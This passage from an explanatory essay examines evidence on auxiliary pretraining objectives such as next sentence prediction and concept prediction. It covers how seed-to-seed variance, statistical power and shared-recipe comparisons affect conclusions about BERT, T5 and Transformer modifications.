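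The best evidence in the ALBERT paper is a diagnostic test. A model trained on next sentence prediction was 90.5% accurate on that task but only 52.0% accurate at telling whether segments were in order, where guessing would give about 50%. A model trained on sentence order was 86.5% accurate on its own task and 78.9% accurate on next sentence prediction. These results point to a specific fault in BERT's training examples, which comparing benchmark scores could not have done.

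The benchmark scores are harder to interpret. The swapped segments come from the same document, so the new task also avoids filling half the inputs with unrelated text. Lan and colleagues describe their model without a sentence task as "XLNet- and RoBERTa-style", but XLNet used paired segments and RoBERTa used continuous text. It isn't clear which input format this model was trained on, so it also isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the loss.

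Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues (2023), in *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape*, repeated the comparison on the British National Corpus, a balanced collection of British English. They expected a second objective to extract more from so little text. The three studies average different tasks, so only scores in the same row are comparable:

| Study | Masking only | Plus next sentence | Plus sentence order |
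|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | 79.0 | 79.2 | 80.1 |
| Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz | 78.8 | 77.5 | 79.1 |
| Samuel and colleagues | 88.2 | 88.6 | 88.3 |

Next sentence prediction ranks last in one study, second in another and first in the third. In Samuel and colleagues' study, which used the British National Corpus, the differences between objectives are smaller than the spread of about 0.5 between evaluation runs, so that study's ranking means little. They concluded that their hypothesis was wrong and advised against complicating pretraining with a second objective. Hiding runs of adjacent tokens, instead of single ones, raised their average score to 89.2, more than either sentence task did.

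On HANS, a test that models fail if they rely on shortcuts such as shared words, training on next sentence prediction lowered the score from 64.4 to 60.5, while training on sentence order left it almost unchanged at 64.2. This fits the suspicion that models solve next sentence prediction by noticing shared vocabulary, although all the runs may come from a single pretrained model of each kind.

The strongest evidence for sentence tasks is in *StructBERT*, where Wang, Bi and colleagues (2019) trained a model to predict whether the second segment of text followed the first, preceded it or came from another document. Removing this task lowered the average score over eight runs with different seeds from 85.4 to 84.1 on MNLI and from 90.6 to 89.1 on SQuAD. The researchers don't specify whether the reduced model used BERT's sentence task instead or none, so the gain could be relative to either.

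StructBERT also learned to restore the order of three shuffled words. Without that task, its accuracy on CoLA fell from 85.8 to 81.7. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz tried a version of the same task and found no benefit on CoLA or on average. They noted that the StructBERT paper lacked details and code, and wrote that "implementation details may be at fault". Training length may also explain the different results, since StructBERT was trained for 40 passes through a similar body of text and the later study made fewer than three.

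### What a failed ablation refutes

Philosophers of science know this difficulty as the Duhem-Quine problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine. A hypothesis produces a testable prediction only in combination with other assumptions. If the prediction fails, something in the combination is false, but logic doesn't identify which part:

(H and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) implies P

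P is false

Therefore at least one of H, A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ is false

For next sentence prediction, H could be that learning how passages connect improves language understanding, and P could be that benchmark scores rise. To get from H to P, researchers must assume that random pairs teach the model to recognize connection rather than topic, that the pairs don't take too much context away from the model, that the loss has a sensible weight, that training lasts long enough and that the benchmark can detect the improvement. The split-input experiment showed a problem with the assumption about context and ALBERT's diagnostic test with the one about topic, but neither result settles whether H is true.

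*The Duhem-Quine thesis and the dark matter problem* (2015) points out that researchers also cannot be certain their list of assumptions is complete. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) gives an example from machine learning. Two sets of experiments compare the same three optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Using different settings for just one of them, Adam, is enough to produce inconsistent conclusions about which optimiser performs well.

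One objection is that researchers can defend any objective forever by blaming its implementation. *Putnam's Critical and Explanatory Tendencies Interpreted from a Machine Learning Perspective* (2025) recounts the philosopher Hilary Putnam's suggestion that scientists revise their auxiliary assumptions before they give up a theory. Sometimes they are right to, as when Uranus strayed from the orbit Newton's theory predicted and astronomers kept the theory, blamed an unseen planet, and found Neptune. Some astronomers later explained Mercury's orbit the same way, but there was no such planet, and Newton's theory was wrong. Researchers must at some point stop blaming the implementation, especially when testing each new explanation requires another training run.

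Physicists still manage to decide between rival hypotheses. According to *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (2018), a study of the discovery of the Higgs boson, they test the rivals with identical auxiliary assumptions, and they also test those assumptions separately under many conditions. Training a model on split inputs without the loss is a small example of testing an assumption separately. Machine learning researchers rarely have the budget to do this for every assumption, but they can at least require anyone who blames the implementation to name a fault and predict what repairing it will change.

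ALBERT's developers met that requirement, and the repaired task did better in their own tests. In two later studies it gained 0.3 and 0.1 points, both within the noise. A developer with a limited budget could reasonably stop trying sentence-order tasks after these results, but they are weaker evidence that models can learn nothing useful from how sentences connect, particularly since Quick Thoughts, which also uses adjacent sentences, was the best of the 14 tasks.

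### Predicting concepts

Several teams have recently tried objectives that concern meaning instead of exact words, and their results depend just as heavily on implementation. *NITP* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that predicts both the next token and an internal representation of that token, taken from one of the model's own early layers. Adding the second prediction helped. But when the researchers shifted its target by one token, to the representation at the current position, training went badly and performance fell.

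Other objectives seem to work only when combined with a change to the model. *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (2025), from Meta, describes a model that predicts abstract features and mixes them into its internal state. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features. The researchers found that the gains required both the prediction and the mixing.

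Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, tested the losses separately while keeping the architecture fixed. Their model, ConceptLM, averages the representations of four tokens into one "concept" and predicts the next concept. One extra loss scores that prediction, and another maintains a codebook, a learned set of standard vectors from which the model builds its predictions. The ablation used a version based on a 160-million-parameter model:

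| Losses | Average accuracy on nine tasks | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 39.6 | 69.3 |
| Plus codebook | 39.8 | 75.6 |
| Plus concept prediction | 39.5 | 76.3 |
| Plus both | 40.3 | 68.1 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Researchers who added only concept prediction would have seen no gain in accuracy and worse word prediction, and would probably have dropped it. (In each of the top two rows, the individual task scores average 39.4, not the published 39.6 and 39.8, but this doesn't change the pattern.) The full method's advantage is also small. A plain model with two extra ordinary layers scored 40.1.

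The choice of evaluation can also determine whether an objective looks useful. In *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026) trained models to accept any word from a set of near-equivalents, such as "placed", "positioned" and "put". The models matched human judgements of similarity more closely and did better at classification, but their overall perplexity rose slightly, so the objective would look mildly harmful if judged on perplexity alone.

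Claims that an objective works need the same scrutiny. In *Beyond Tokens*, Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B extra training on about 8,000 sentences with a similar objective, and reported that concept models were consistently better than ordinary ones on seven benchmarks. Their scores don't support this. On SNLI, where each question has three possible answers, an ordinary next-token baseline had the best score, 87%. One concept variant scored 82% after training on scientific abstracts but 35%, close to chance, after training on news. Swings this large suggest that some fine-tuning runs failed, in which case the scores are weak evidence about either objective.

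### Gains in small models

These experiments do not show that dropping auxiliary tasks caused a lasting loss. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz obtained their gains with models of 110 million parameters. RoBERTa, with 355 million parameters and no auxiliary task, scored 87.9 on the same GLUE test set, almost eight points above their best model. It had trained on about 12 times as much text and processed 2.2 trillion tokens, roughly 70 times as many as they used. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz warned that the scores were not comparable, and comparing them doesn't show whether RoBERTa would have done better with Quick Thoughts. But developers could clearly get much larger gains from scale than anyone had shown from auxiliary tasks, and a model may learn the same things from scale.

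Limited evidence suggests that the benefit does not disappear with more training. On GLUE's development set, the best combination led masking alone by 2.9 points after 10 billion tokens and by 3.2 points after 32 billion, but RoBERTa was trained on far more tokens than that.

Wang and colleagues came closer to a direct test by training the finished RoBERTa model further with StructBERT's two objectives. An ensemble of the resulting models scored 89.0 on GLUE, compared with 88.5 for an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They reported no control in which RoBERTa was trained for the same additional time without the new objectives, so the half-point gain could come from the extra training or from how they built the ensemble.

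The largest recent test of concept prediction has better controls. The Intern-NCP Team's *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes an 8.9-billion-parameter model trained on 5.73 trillion tokens. On average, it scored 2.45 points higher than OLMo-3-7B, a smaller open model trained on the same data, after the main stage of pretraining, and 0.59 points higher after a second stage. To find the source of the gain, the team added the concept module, then extra connections between layers, then the concept loss, and compared the models over the first 200 billion tokens. Each addition lowered the training loss. The complete model used 85% as much computation as a plain model of equal size, and came close to the plain model's training loss but did not beat it.

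That ablation therefore supports the concept loss as a way to save computation, if training loss is a good guide to ability. In the main stage, benchmark scores rose as training loss fell. But in the second stage, the team tried three configurations, and those with lower training loss did worse on the benchmarks.

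## How much scores vary when only the seed changes

Most of the score differences used to judge next sentence prediction were smaller than a point. To tell whether such a small difference means anything, researchers need to know how much a score changes when they repeat a training run and change only the seed. Teams that have measured this report changes from a tenth of a point to more than four, partly because they repeated different parts of training and averaged over different numbers of tests.

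### Repeating the run

For *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu pretrained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds. Accuracy on individual benchmarks varied by 2 to 4 percentage points, while academic papers on models of this size often report gains of about 2 points. If those figures are the gap between the best and worst of the eight runs, the standard deviation is roughly 0.7 to 1.4 points, because eight draws from a normal distribution typically span about 2.8 standard deviations. Scores varied relatively little on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a short description, and so did perplexity on Wikipedia text.

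Averages over many benchmarks also vary less, since a lucky score on one task partly cancels an unlucky score on another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* tested a short warm-up on artificial sequences, such as interleaved brackets, before ordinary pretraining. Three training runs of its 3-billion-parameter baseline, which had no warm-up, averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over ten benchmarks, a standard deviation of about 0.25.

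In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of cleaning web text by pretraining 400-million-parameter models on the results, with five seeds for each. Their main score is an average over 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Models trained on text from their own system averaged 0.154 and models trained on text from a rival system averaged 0.142, with standard deviations just under 0.004. Every run in the first group scored higher than every run in the second. Five seeds are enough to tell two methods apart when the gap is more than three times the standard deviation, as it was here.

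In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained twenty models of about a billion parameters. Ten differed only in their initial weights and ten only in the order of their training data, and scores varied within both groups. The team also measured how much scores fluctuated between checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during a single run. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more near the end of training also varied more between runs. This fluctuation accounted for 82% of the differences between benchmarks in sensitivity to initial weights, and 86% of those in sensitivity to data order.

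A team can therefore use checkpoints to identify which benchmarks are likely to be noisy, with little extra compute. But this correlation doesn't show that scores vary as much between checkpoints as between seeds, so the team can't simply use one measure of variation in place of the other.

The largest spread comes from fine-tuning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes an attempt to teach existing models to reason in Greek. When accuracy barely changed, the researchers blamed their training data and built five more datasets. Eventually they trained one configuration of an Alibaba model three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had inferred from single runs, and they had to withdraw five conclusions they had already written down.

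They compared this spread with sampling error, which is how much a score would change if the benchmark had drawn different questions. For 1,000 questions, they put sampling error at plus or minus 3.4 points and called the variation from training roughly twice as large. They don't explain that ratio. If 3.4 is the usual 95% margin, the corresponding standard deviation is about 1.7, and the 4.4 they measured across seeds is about two and a half times that. Most published error bars on benchmark scores reflect only sampling error, so they can leave out the larger source of uncertainty.

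However, the three Greek scores don't look like ordinary variation between seeds. In the bad run, the model failed to put its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, against 10% and 3% in the others, and its logic score fell from about 55 to 36. The researchers suspected an occasional breakdown. This is weak evidence about pretraining, but it matters for models like BERT, whose downstream scores are measured after fine-tuning and so include random variation from both stages.

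### Branching from a late checkpoint

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, reported a much smaller spread. Their method puts a web address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each training document for the first 90% of pretraining, then switches to ordinary text. On a model with 1.6 billion parameters, it raised the average score over ten tasks from 55.7 to 56.7, with a single run behind each score.

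To estimate the noise, the team took the ordinary model at 90% of the way through training and finished the run three times, each time with different text. The average scores were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A gain of 1.0 looks large beside that, at ten times the size.

But the three models had the same initial weights and had read the same 144 billion tokens in the same order. Only the last 16 billion differed. By then the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, had fallen to about an eighth of its peak, so the branches had little chance to move apart. It is a bit like estimating how much marathon times vary by having one runner repeat the last four kilometres. The test measures this part of the variation correctly, but it leaves out whatever the initial weights and the first 90% of the data contribute:

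total variance = variance from the shared part + variance from the last 10%

(Variance is the square of the standard deviation. The equation assumes that the two parts don't interact.)

The gain may well be real anyway. A gap of 1.0 between two single runs would be hard to put down to chance if full reruns had a standard deviation of 0.25, as in the bracket study, but not if the standard deviation were 0.5. The better evidence is that Gao and colleagues found gains at all four model sizes they tried and on two further collections of text. If the method did nothing, all six comparisons would favour it only about one time in 64. Teams that can't afford to repeat a run often train in several settings, and agreement between those settings can partly substitute for reruns.

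### How many seeds a comparison needs

Suppose researchers train two arms, one with an auxiliary objective and one without, using *n* seeds for each. Let σ be the standard deviation between seeds, and assume it is the same in both arms. The average of *n* independent runs has variance σ²/*n*. When they subtract one average from the other, the variances add up to 2σ²/*n*, so the standard error of the difference is

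standard error = σ × √(2/n)

On the usual 5% test, a difference counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true gain of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass only half the time, because chance pushes the observed gain below the true one as often as above it. To pass 80% of the time, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

detectable gain ≈ 2.8 × σ × √(2/n)

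Suppose σ is 0.21 points, a figure from a comparison of many methods under a common recipe, and the objective truly adds 0.3 points.

| Seeds per arm | Standard error | Gain detectable 80% of the time | Chance of detecting a true gain of 0.3 | Chance that it looks like a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 17% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 30% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 42% | 4% |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 62% | 1% |
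| 8 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 82% | 0.2% |

With one run per arm, the helpful objective scores lower than the baseline about one time in six, and the researchers detect its benefit about 17% of the time. They need about eight seeds per arm for an 80% chance of detecting it. The number of seeds needed is proportional to (σ/gain)², where σ is the standard deviation of scores across seeds, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many seeds.

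The table also treats σ as known. If researchers have to estimate it from the same runs, they need a slightly stricter test and about nine seeds per arm.

Low power also inflates the gains that reach significance. With one run per arm, an observed gain must be at least 0.58 points to count as significant, so if the true gain is 0.3 points, any significant gain is at least 1.9 times too large. A second team that measures the gain accurately will find about half the reported gain or less, and may conclude that the objective doesn't work.

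We can apply the same threshold to the evidence on next sentence prediction. Suppose σ was 0.21 for each task, which is probably too low because single tasks tend to be noisier than averages. When Devlin and colleagues removed the objective from BERT, the 3.5-point drop on QNLI easily exceeded the threshold of 0.58. The 0.6-point drop on SQuAD barely did, and the other three drops fell short. RoBERTa's 0.7-point gain on MNLI also passes, but it would fail if σ were 0.26. Nobody measured σ for MNLI, so passing the threshold is weak evidence that the gain is real.

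Yu and colleagues compared their system with one rival across five seeds, but at that model size the strongest competitor was a set of filtering rules. Their system beat those rules by 0.007 in a comparison of single runs, and the standard error of such a difference is about 0.005. Of these two advantages, only the one over the rival is well supported.

Few teams can run eight seeds per arm. Gao and colleagues' main model took 1,536 hours of GPU time, so one pair of runs takes 3,072 hours and eight pairs take 24,576. The Greek study calculated that a 90% chance of detecting its largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, would require about 11 seeds per arm, and that a 3.2-point effect would require about 40. Its researchers did not have the resources to run either number. The same arithmetic applies to any comparison of trained models, including tests of safety methods.

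### How well three runs measure the spread

Many teams that do repeat their runs stop at three, and three runs give only a rough idea of σ. If *s* is the standard deviation of three scores and the scores follow a normal distribution, then 2*s*²/σ² follows a known distribution, chi-squared with two degrees of freedom. It lies between 0.051 and 7.38 in 95% of cases. Solving for σ at each end gives

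0.52 × s < σ < 6.3 × s

So the true spread could plausibly be anywhere from about half the estimate to six times it. For the Greek study, where *s* is 4.4, the interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. The upper end is hardly believable for a model that scores in the 70s, but we can't rule it out from three runs alone. The interval also relies on scores being normally distributed, and one of the three runs collapsed, which is some reason to doubt that they are.

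It is hard to plan how many seeds to run from a standard deviation estimated on three pilot runs. If the estimate is 0.21, detecting a gain of 0.3 could take anywhere from about two to about 300 seeds per arm.

With five runs, the interval shrinks to between 0.6 and 2.9 times the estimate, and with ten, to between 0.7 and 1.8 times. Researchers can also pool repeats from several arms if they assume that all the arms are equally noisy. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz, who ran three of their designs five times each, could have pooled all 15 runs and narrowed the interval for σ to between 0.7 and 1.7 times the estimate.

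Three runs that happen to score close together can make a meaningless gain look reliable, and one bad run can make a team dismiss a good method. The second mistake may be more common where training occasionally fails, because one failed run in three both lowers the average and increases the spread.

### Showing that an objective has no useful effect

A non-significant result can be compatible with a useful effect, as in Halsey's red deer example. With one run per arm and a σ of 0.21, an observed gain of 0.1 has a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.7. That range includes zero, but also a gain of 0.5, which many developers would welcome.

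An equivalence test can close it. Once researchers have set their margin (the smallest difference they would care about), they run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gain as large as the margin and one to rule out a loss that large. If both pass at the 5% level, the researchers can call the two arms equivalent for their purposes. This amounts to checking whether a 90% interval for the difference fits entirely inside the margin. (The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% outside it, one at each end.)

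Suppose the equivalence margin is 0.3 points and the observed gain is 0.05. With eight seeds per arm, the interval runs from −0.12 to 0.22, which is within the margin, so a useful gain is unlikely. With three seeds, it runs from −0.23 to 0.33, which exceeds the margin, so a useful gain can't be ruled out. With one seed, the interval extends 0.49 points on either side of the observed gain, so no result could establish equivalence.

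If the objective has no effect, researchers need about nine seeds per arm for an 80% chance of showing this. Showing that an objective helps takes about as many runs. A developer who only wants to drop the objective can skip the test for harm, since they would drop a harmful objective too, but they still need about six seeds per arm to rule out a useful gain.

In the bracket study, researchers trained three pairs of models of the same size on the same data mixture, with one model in each pair getting the warm-up. The warm-up raised the ten-benchmark average by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 2.1. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, the changes were −0.3, +0.1 and +0.9, with a 95% interval of −1.3 to 1.8. The BLiMP result isn't significant, but if a one-point improvement would matter, it isn't evidence of equivalence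 either, because the 90% interval reaches 1.3.

The study's title says that the warm-up does not survive "as a Grammatical Prior", meaning a head start on grammar. In the text, the researchers are more cautious and claim "no consistent evidence" for one. That wording fits the three pairs, and they also relied on results from many other combinations of model size and data.

Liu and colleagues wrote that removing next sentence prediction "matches or slightly improves" performance. "Matches" is a claim of equivalence, but they didn't specify how small a difference would count as a match. They also probably did only one pretraining run per input format, which is too few to rule out a useful effect from the objective.

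### Cheaper ways to reduce the noise

The simplest way to save compute is to average the scores of several checkpoints near the end of a run, which requires some extra evaluation but no extra training. In one 500-million-parameter comparison in the bracket study, the warm-up appeared to raise the BLiMP score by 2.9 points at the final checkpoint. Averaged over the last six checkpoints, the change was −0.3 points, and only two of the six scored higher with the warm-up. Across twelve combinations of model size and data, averaging reversed the direction of the BLiMP result in six but never reversed the result on the ten-benchmark average.

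Averaging checkpoints can't remove the luck that all of a run's checkpoints share, such as their initial weights. Even after averaging, the bracket study's baseline scored 79.7, 80.2 and 81.3 on BLiMP with its three seeds. Heineman and colleagues also found only modest benefits. When they used very small models to predict which of two larger models would do better, averaging checkpoints raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3% on a 30-task average. On some individual tasks, it made almost no difference or lowered the share slightly.

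Researchers can also choose benchmarks that separate good models from bad ones more clearly. Heineman and colleagues defined two quantities for this:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ average score, across models trained with similar computing power

noise = standard deviation ÷ average score, across the last few checkpoints of one model

CommonsenseQA and MMLU, two question-answering benchmarks, had almost the same signal in one comparison, 0.056 and 0.054. The noise was 0.010 for CommonsenseQA and 0.004 for MMLU, so their signal-to-noise ratios (signal divided by noise) were about 6 and 14.

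To test the ratio, the team used models trained on 25 different collections of text. For each pair of collections, they checked whether small models ranked the two in the same order as models of about a billion parameters did. They called the share of pairs ranked the same way "decision accuracy". Across benchmarks, decision accuracy had little relation to signal alone or noise alone, but its correlation with the ratio was 0.79, so the ratio accounted for about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy. These figures may be slightly too high, because the team tried more than twenty definitions of signal and kept the one that predicted best.

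Signal also depends on which models are compared. On a benchmark with an average score of 50%, a signal of 0.054 means that scores for the best and worst text collections differed by 2.7 points. If an auxiliary objective changes the score by only half a point, the signal-to-noise ratio for judging that objective is less than a fifth as large, so a benchmark that is good enough for choosing data can still be too noisy for choosing objectives.

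The team got a larger improvement by changing how it scored the answers. It measured how much probability the model gave to the correct answer, in bits per byte of text (lower is better), instead of counting correct answers. Counting misses some progress, because a small model may get every hard mathematics problem wrong while gradually assigning more probability to the right solutions. The decision accuracies below are for 150-million-parameter models used to predict the ranking of the larger ones, where guessing would give about 50%.

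| Benchmark | Ratio, correct answers | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, correct answers | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| HellaSwag (continuations) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

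The team defines decision accuracy using the same kind of score for the small and large models. The high figures for bits per byte therefore show that small models' bits per byte predicts large models' bits per byte, which isn't quite the same as predicting which large models will answer more questions correctly.

The bigger danger is that a measure may vary little between seeds and still be misleading. Gao and colleagues' method made perplexity on held-out text slightly worse, at 13.3 against 13.2, but raised the average task score by a point. An ordinary model they trained on 50% more text had clearly better perplexity, at 12.9, but the same task average as the new method. A team that trusted perplexity because of its stability would have dropped a method that probably works.

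Dropping noisy tasks carries a similar risk, because an objective may help mainly on the tasks that are dropped. Heineman and colleagues found that using only 16 of MMLU's subjects gave a better signal-to-noise ratio than the full set and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. But in Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz's tests, sentence-order prediction gained most on RTE, a small, unstable benchmark that such a filter might remove. Running RTE with more seeds would be better than dropping it.

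Sometimes the most stable measure is also the one closest to the method's purpose. In the Greek study, the base model never reasoned in Greek, while all three fine-tuned runs did so almost every time, even though their accuracy differed by up to 7.7 points. The researchers caution that a measure at its maximum has little room to vary. But the length of the reasoning has no such maximum, and it ranged only from 132 to 152 words.

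Researchers can also give both arms the same seeds, which takes little extra compute. If a lucky set of initial weights helps both models, part of the luck cancels when researchers subtract one score from the other. In the bracket study, the two models in each pair started from the same random weights. If their scores had been independent, with a standard deviation of 0.25 each, the gains should have had a standard deviation of about 0.36, but it was about 0.12. Three pairs are too few to show that sharing seeds caused this, and models that train on different objectives may quickly move too far apart for their starting weights to matter.

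Allen-Zhu's solution was to replace ordinary text with artificial tasks that each isolate one skill. In one, the model has to follow a chain of links through a scrambled list, up to 16 steps, without writing down intermediate results. On these tasks, differences between architectures were clear even in small models, while 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on ordinary text scored no better than chance on problems that needed two steps. Early results from larger models trained on ordinary text agreed with the artificial tests. To test an objective like next sentence prediction this way, someone would first have to invent an artificial task that captures how one passage follows from another.

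## Re-testing many methods under one recipe

Repeated runs are easier to afford when many methods share one baseline. If a team trains the baseline *m* times and each new method once, the standard error of each comparison is

standard error = σ × √(1 + 1/*m*)

In a common-recipe comparison, researchers train every method with the same code, data, budget and settings, so that no method wins because its inventors had a better training setup. Large comparisons have found that most proposed improvements bring no clear benefit, but the shared settings can make a good method look useless. Results also vary by chance. If independent runs of each method have standard deviation σ, the difference between one run of a new method and the baseline average has a standard deviation of 1.41σ with one baseline run, 1.15σ with three and 1.05σ with ten.

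### T5's comparison of objectives

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, compared training objectives while developing T5, a Google model that handles every task by turning one text into another. They pretrained each version, with about 220 million parameters, on 34 billion tokens of filtered web text. They also trained the baseline ten times from scratch. Its scores had standard deviations of 0.24 on GLUE, 0.34 on SQuAD (exact matches) and 0.42 on SuperGLUE, and the team assumed that every variant's scores would vary by the same amount.

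| Objective | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a passage from its opening | 80.69 | 77.99 | 65.27 |
| Put shuffled tokens back in order | 73.17 | 67.61 | 58.47 |
| BERT-style masking: rebuild the whole text | 82.96 | 80.65 | 69.85 |
| The same, without random replacement words | 82.32 | 80.10 | 69.28 |
| Predict only the hidden tokens (baseline) | 83.28 | 80.88 | 71.36 |
| The same, with no markers where tokens are missing | 84.44 | 80.52 | 68.67 |
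| Hide runs averaging three tokens | 83.49 | 81.84 | 72.53 |

Masking beat the first two objectives by far more than the noise. The masking variants differed much less from each other. Removing the markers raised the GLUE score, because of a much better result on the grammar test CoLA, but lowered the SuperGLUE score. Hiding runs of tokens, known as span corruption, gained about a point each on SQuAD and SuperGLUE, or roughly 2.7 standard errors.

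Raffel and colleagues concluded that developers should choose among masking objectives mainly by how much computation they require, and that exploring more objectives of this kind might not bring significant gains "for the tasks and model we consider". They also warned that changing one thing at a time could miss an objective that works best on a larger model. Their search was also limited because the later rounds tested only variants of masking, which had won the first round. They tried only one version of unshuffling, and its ten-point loss on GLUE is decisive only against that version.

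### Why most changes to the Transformer did not help

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021) used T5's code and training method to test more than 40 changes to the Transformer, the neural-network design behind BERT, T5 and most later language models. They pretrained each variant once in full, and five more times for an eighth of the usual steps to measure how much results varied between runs. They scored the variants on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation.

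Most changes brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were usually minor changes, such as a new activation function (a simple formula applied inside each layer), changes that made the model bigger or slower, or changes that came from the codebase the team was using. Some verdicts depended on the task. Transparent attention, which adds connections between layers, scored 54.3 on SuperGLUE against the baseline's 71.7. But when both models learned translation from scratch, it scored slightly higher than the baseline, 26.8 to 26.6.

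Narang and colleagues considered five explanations for their results. One was that their code was unusual, but one of the Transformer's inventors had written it and other teams had obtained record results with it. Another was that their tasks were unrepresentative, but the tasks covered most common uses. A third was that they had implemented the changes incorrectly, so they wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. The six who replied all confirmed that the code was correct, but most of the changes remained unchecked.

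The fourth explanation was that they had handicapped the new methods by not tuning settings for them. They answered that a truly useful change shouldn't depend much on settings, and that if it did, at least a few methods should have "got lucky". This argument is weaker than it looks. The settings came from T5, whose design was almost identical to the baseline's, so the baseline was much more likely than any other model to get settings that suited it. The team also made an exception for two methods that did badly with T5's optimiser and trained them with a different one.

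To see how much tuning could help, the researchers tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. With the standard settings, its early loss was 2.40, compared with 2.18 for the baseline. Only two of the configurations improved on 2.40, and the best reached 2.265, which closed about 60% of the gap.

Narang and colleagues preferred the fifth explanation, that changes to the Transformer often don't transfer between implementations and applications. They recommended testing new ideas in several codebases and on a wide range of tasks.

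### Nineteen changes in larger models

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise at Tencent with newer ideas and larger models. Their baseline already included SwiGLU and RMS normalisation, two of the changes that had helped in 2021. They tested 19 changes (20 by their count, which includes the baseline). Each model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 23 billion tokens with the same settings. The main score was average accuracy on 12 downstream tasks.

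Three baseline runs scored 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Zhao and colleagues write in one place that the seeds changed the data order and in another that the order stayed fixed. If only the initial weights changed, the true noise is probably somewhat larger than this.

Six changes scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline average, six scored more than two below, and seven fell in between. After correcting for the number of tests, the team counted two gains and five losses as significant. One of the gains came from Softpick, which alters attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a model gives each earlier token. In the team's implementation, Softpick subtracts the average weight from every token's weight and sets negative results to zero, so tokens with below-average weight have no influence. The other came from HybridNorm, which changes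 where the model rescales its internal values.

The team then trained the baseline and 12 of the changes at 3 billion parameters. The table shows the eight most relevant changes. Gains are in percentage points, and the corrected p-value allows for 19 tests.

| Change | Gain at 1.2B | Corrected p-value at 1.2B | Gain at 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | 0.93 | 0.00015 | 0.95 |
| HybridNorm | 0.67 | 0.027 | Training failed |
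| QK-Norm | 0.53 | 0.23 | 1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| ReLU² | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Selective Attention | 0.45 | 0.61 | 1.07 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.69 |
| Selective Attention + QK-Norm | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.18 |

HybridNorm, one of the two apparent successes, failed to train at 3B with any of its three seeds, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500. A developer who had adopted it because of the smaller test would have wasted a large training run. The opposite error also appears in the table. QK-Norm + GeGLU, which rescales part of the attention calculation and changes the activation function, was not significant at 1.2B even before correction, but it ranked first at 3B.

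All the 3B gains are measured against a single baseline run, so the seven positive results aren't seven independent confirmations. The average gain of these seven changes rose from 0.5 points at 1.2B to 1.2 at 3B. The changes may help larger models more, or the 3B baseline may have scored low by chance. But for chance to account for even the smallest gain, the baseline would have to be 0.93 points too low, more than four times the standard deviation at 1.2B, so most of the gains are probably real.

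The small models were a reasonable guide to which changes would help, but the order of the seven methods, including which helps most, is much less certain. Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.27 between the two model sizes, but the correlation calculated from the published scores is −0.43. With only seven methods, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Five of the seven 3B scores lie within a quarter of a point of each other, and the winner leads QK-Norm by only 0.29.

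Training loss would have been a poor guide to some of the failures. Sigmoid Attention, which removes the requirement that attention weights add up to one, had a loss only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its average score on downstream tasks was 16 points lower. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its accuracy fell from 42% to nearly zero. That accounts for only about 3.5 of the 16 points, and the rest came from other tasks.

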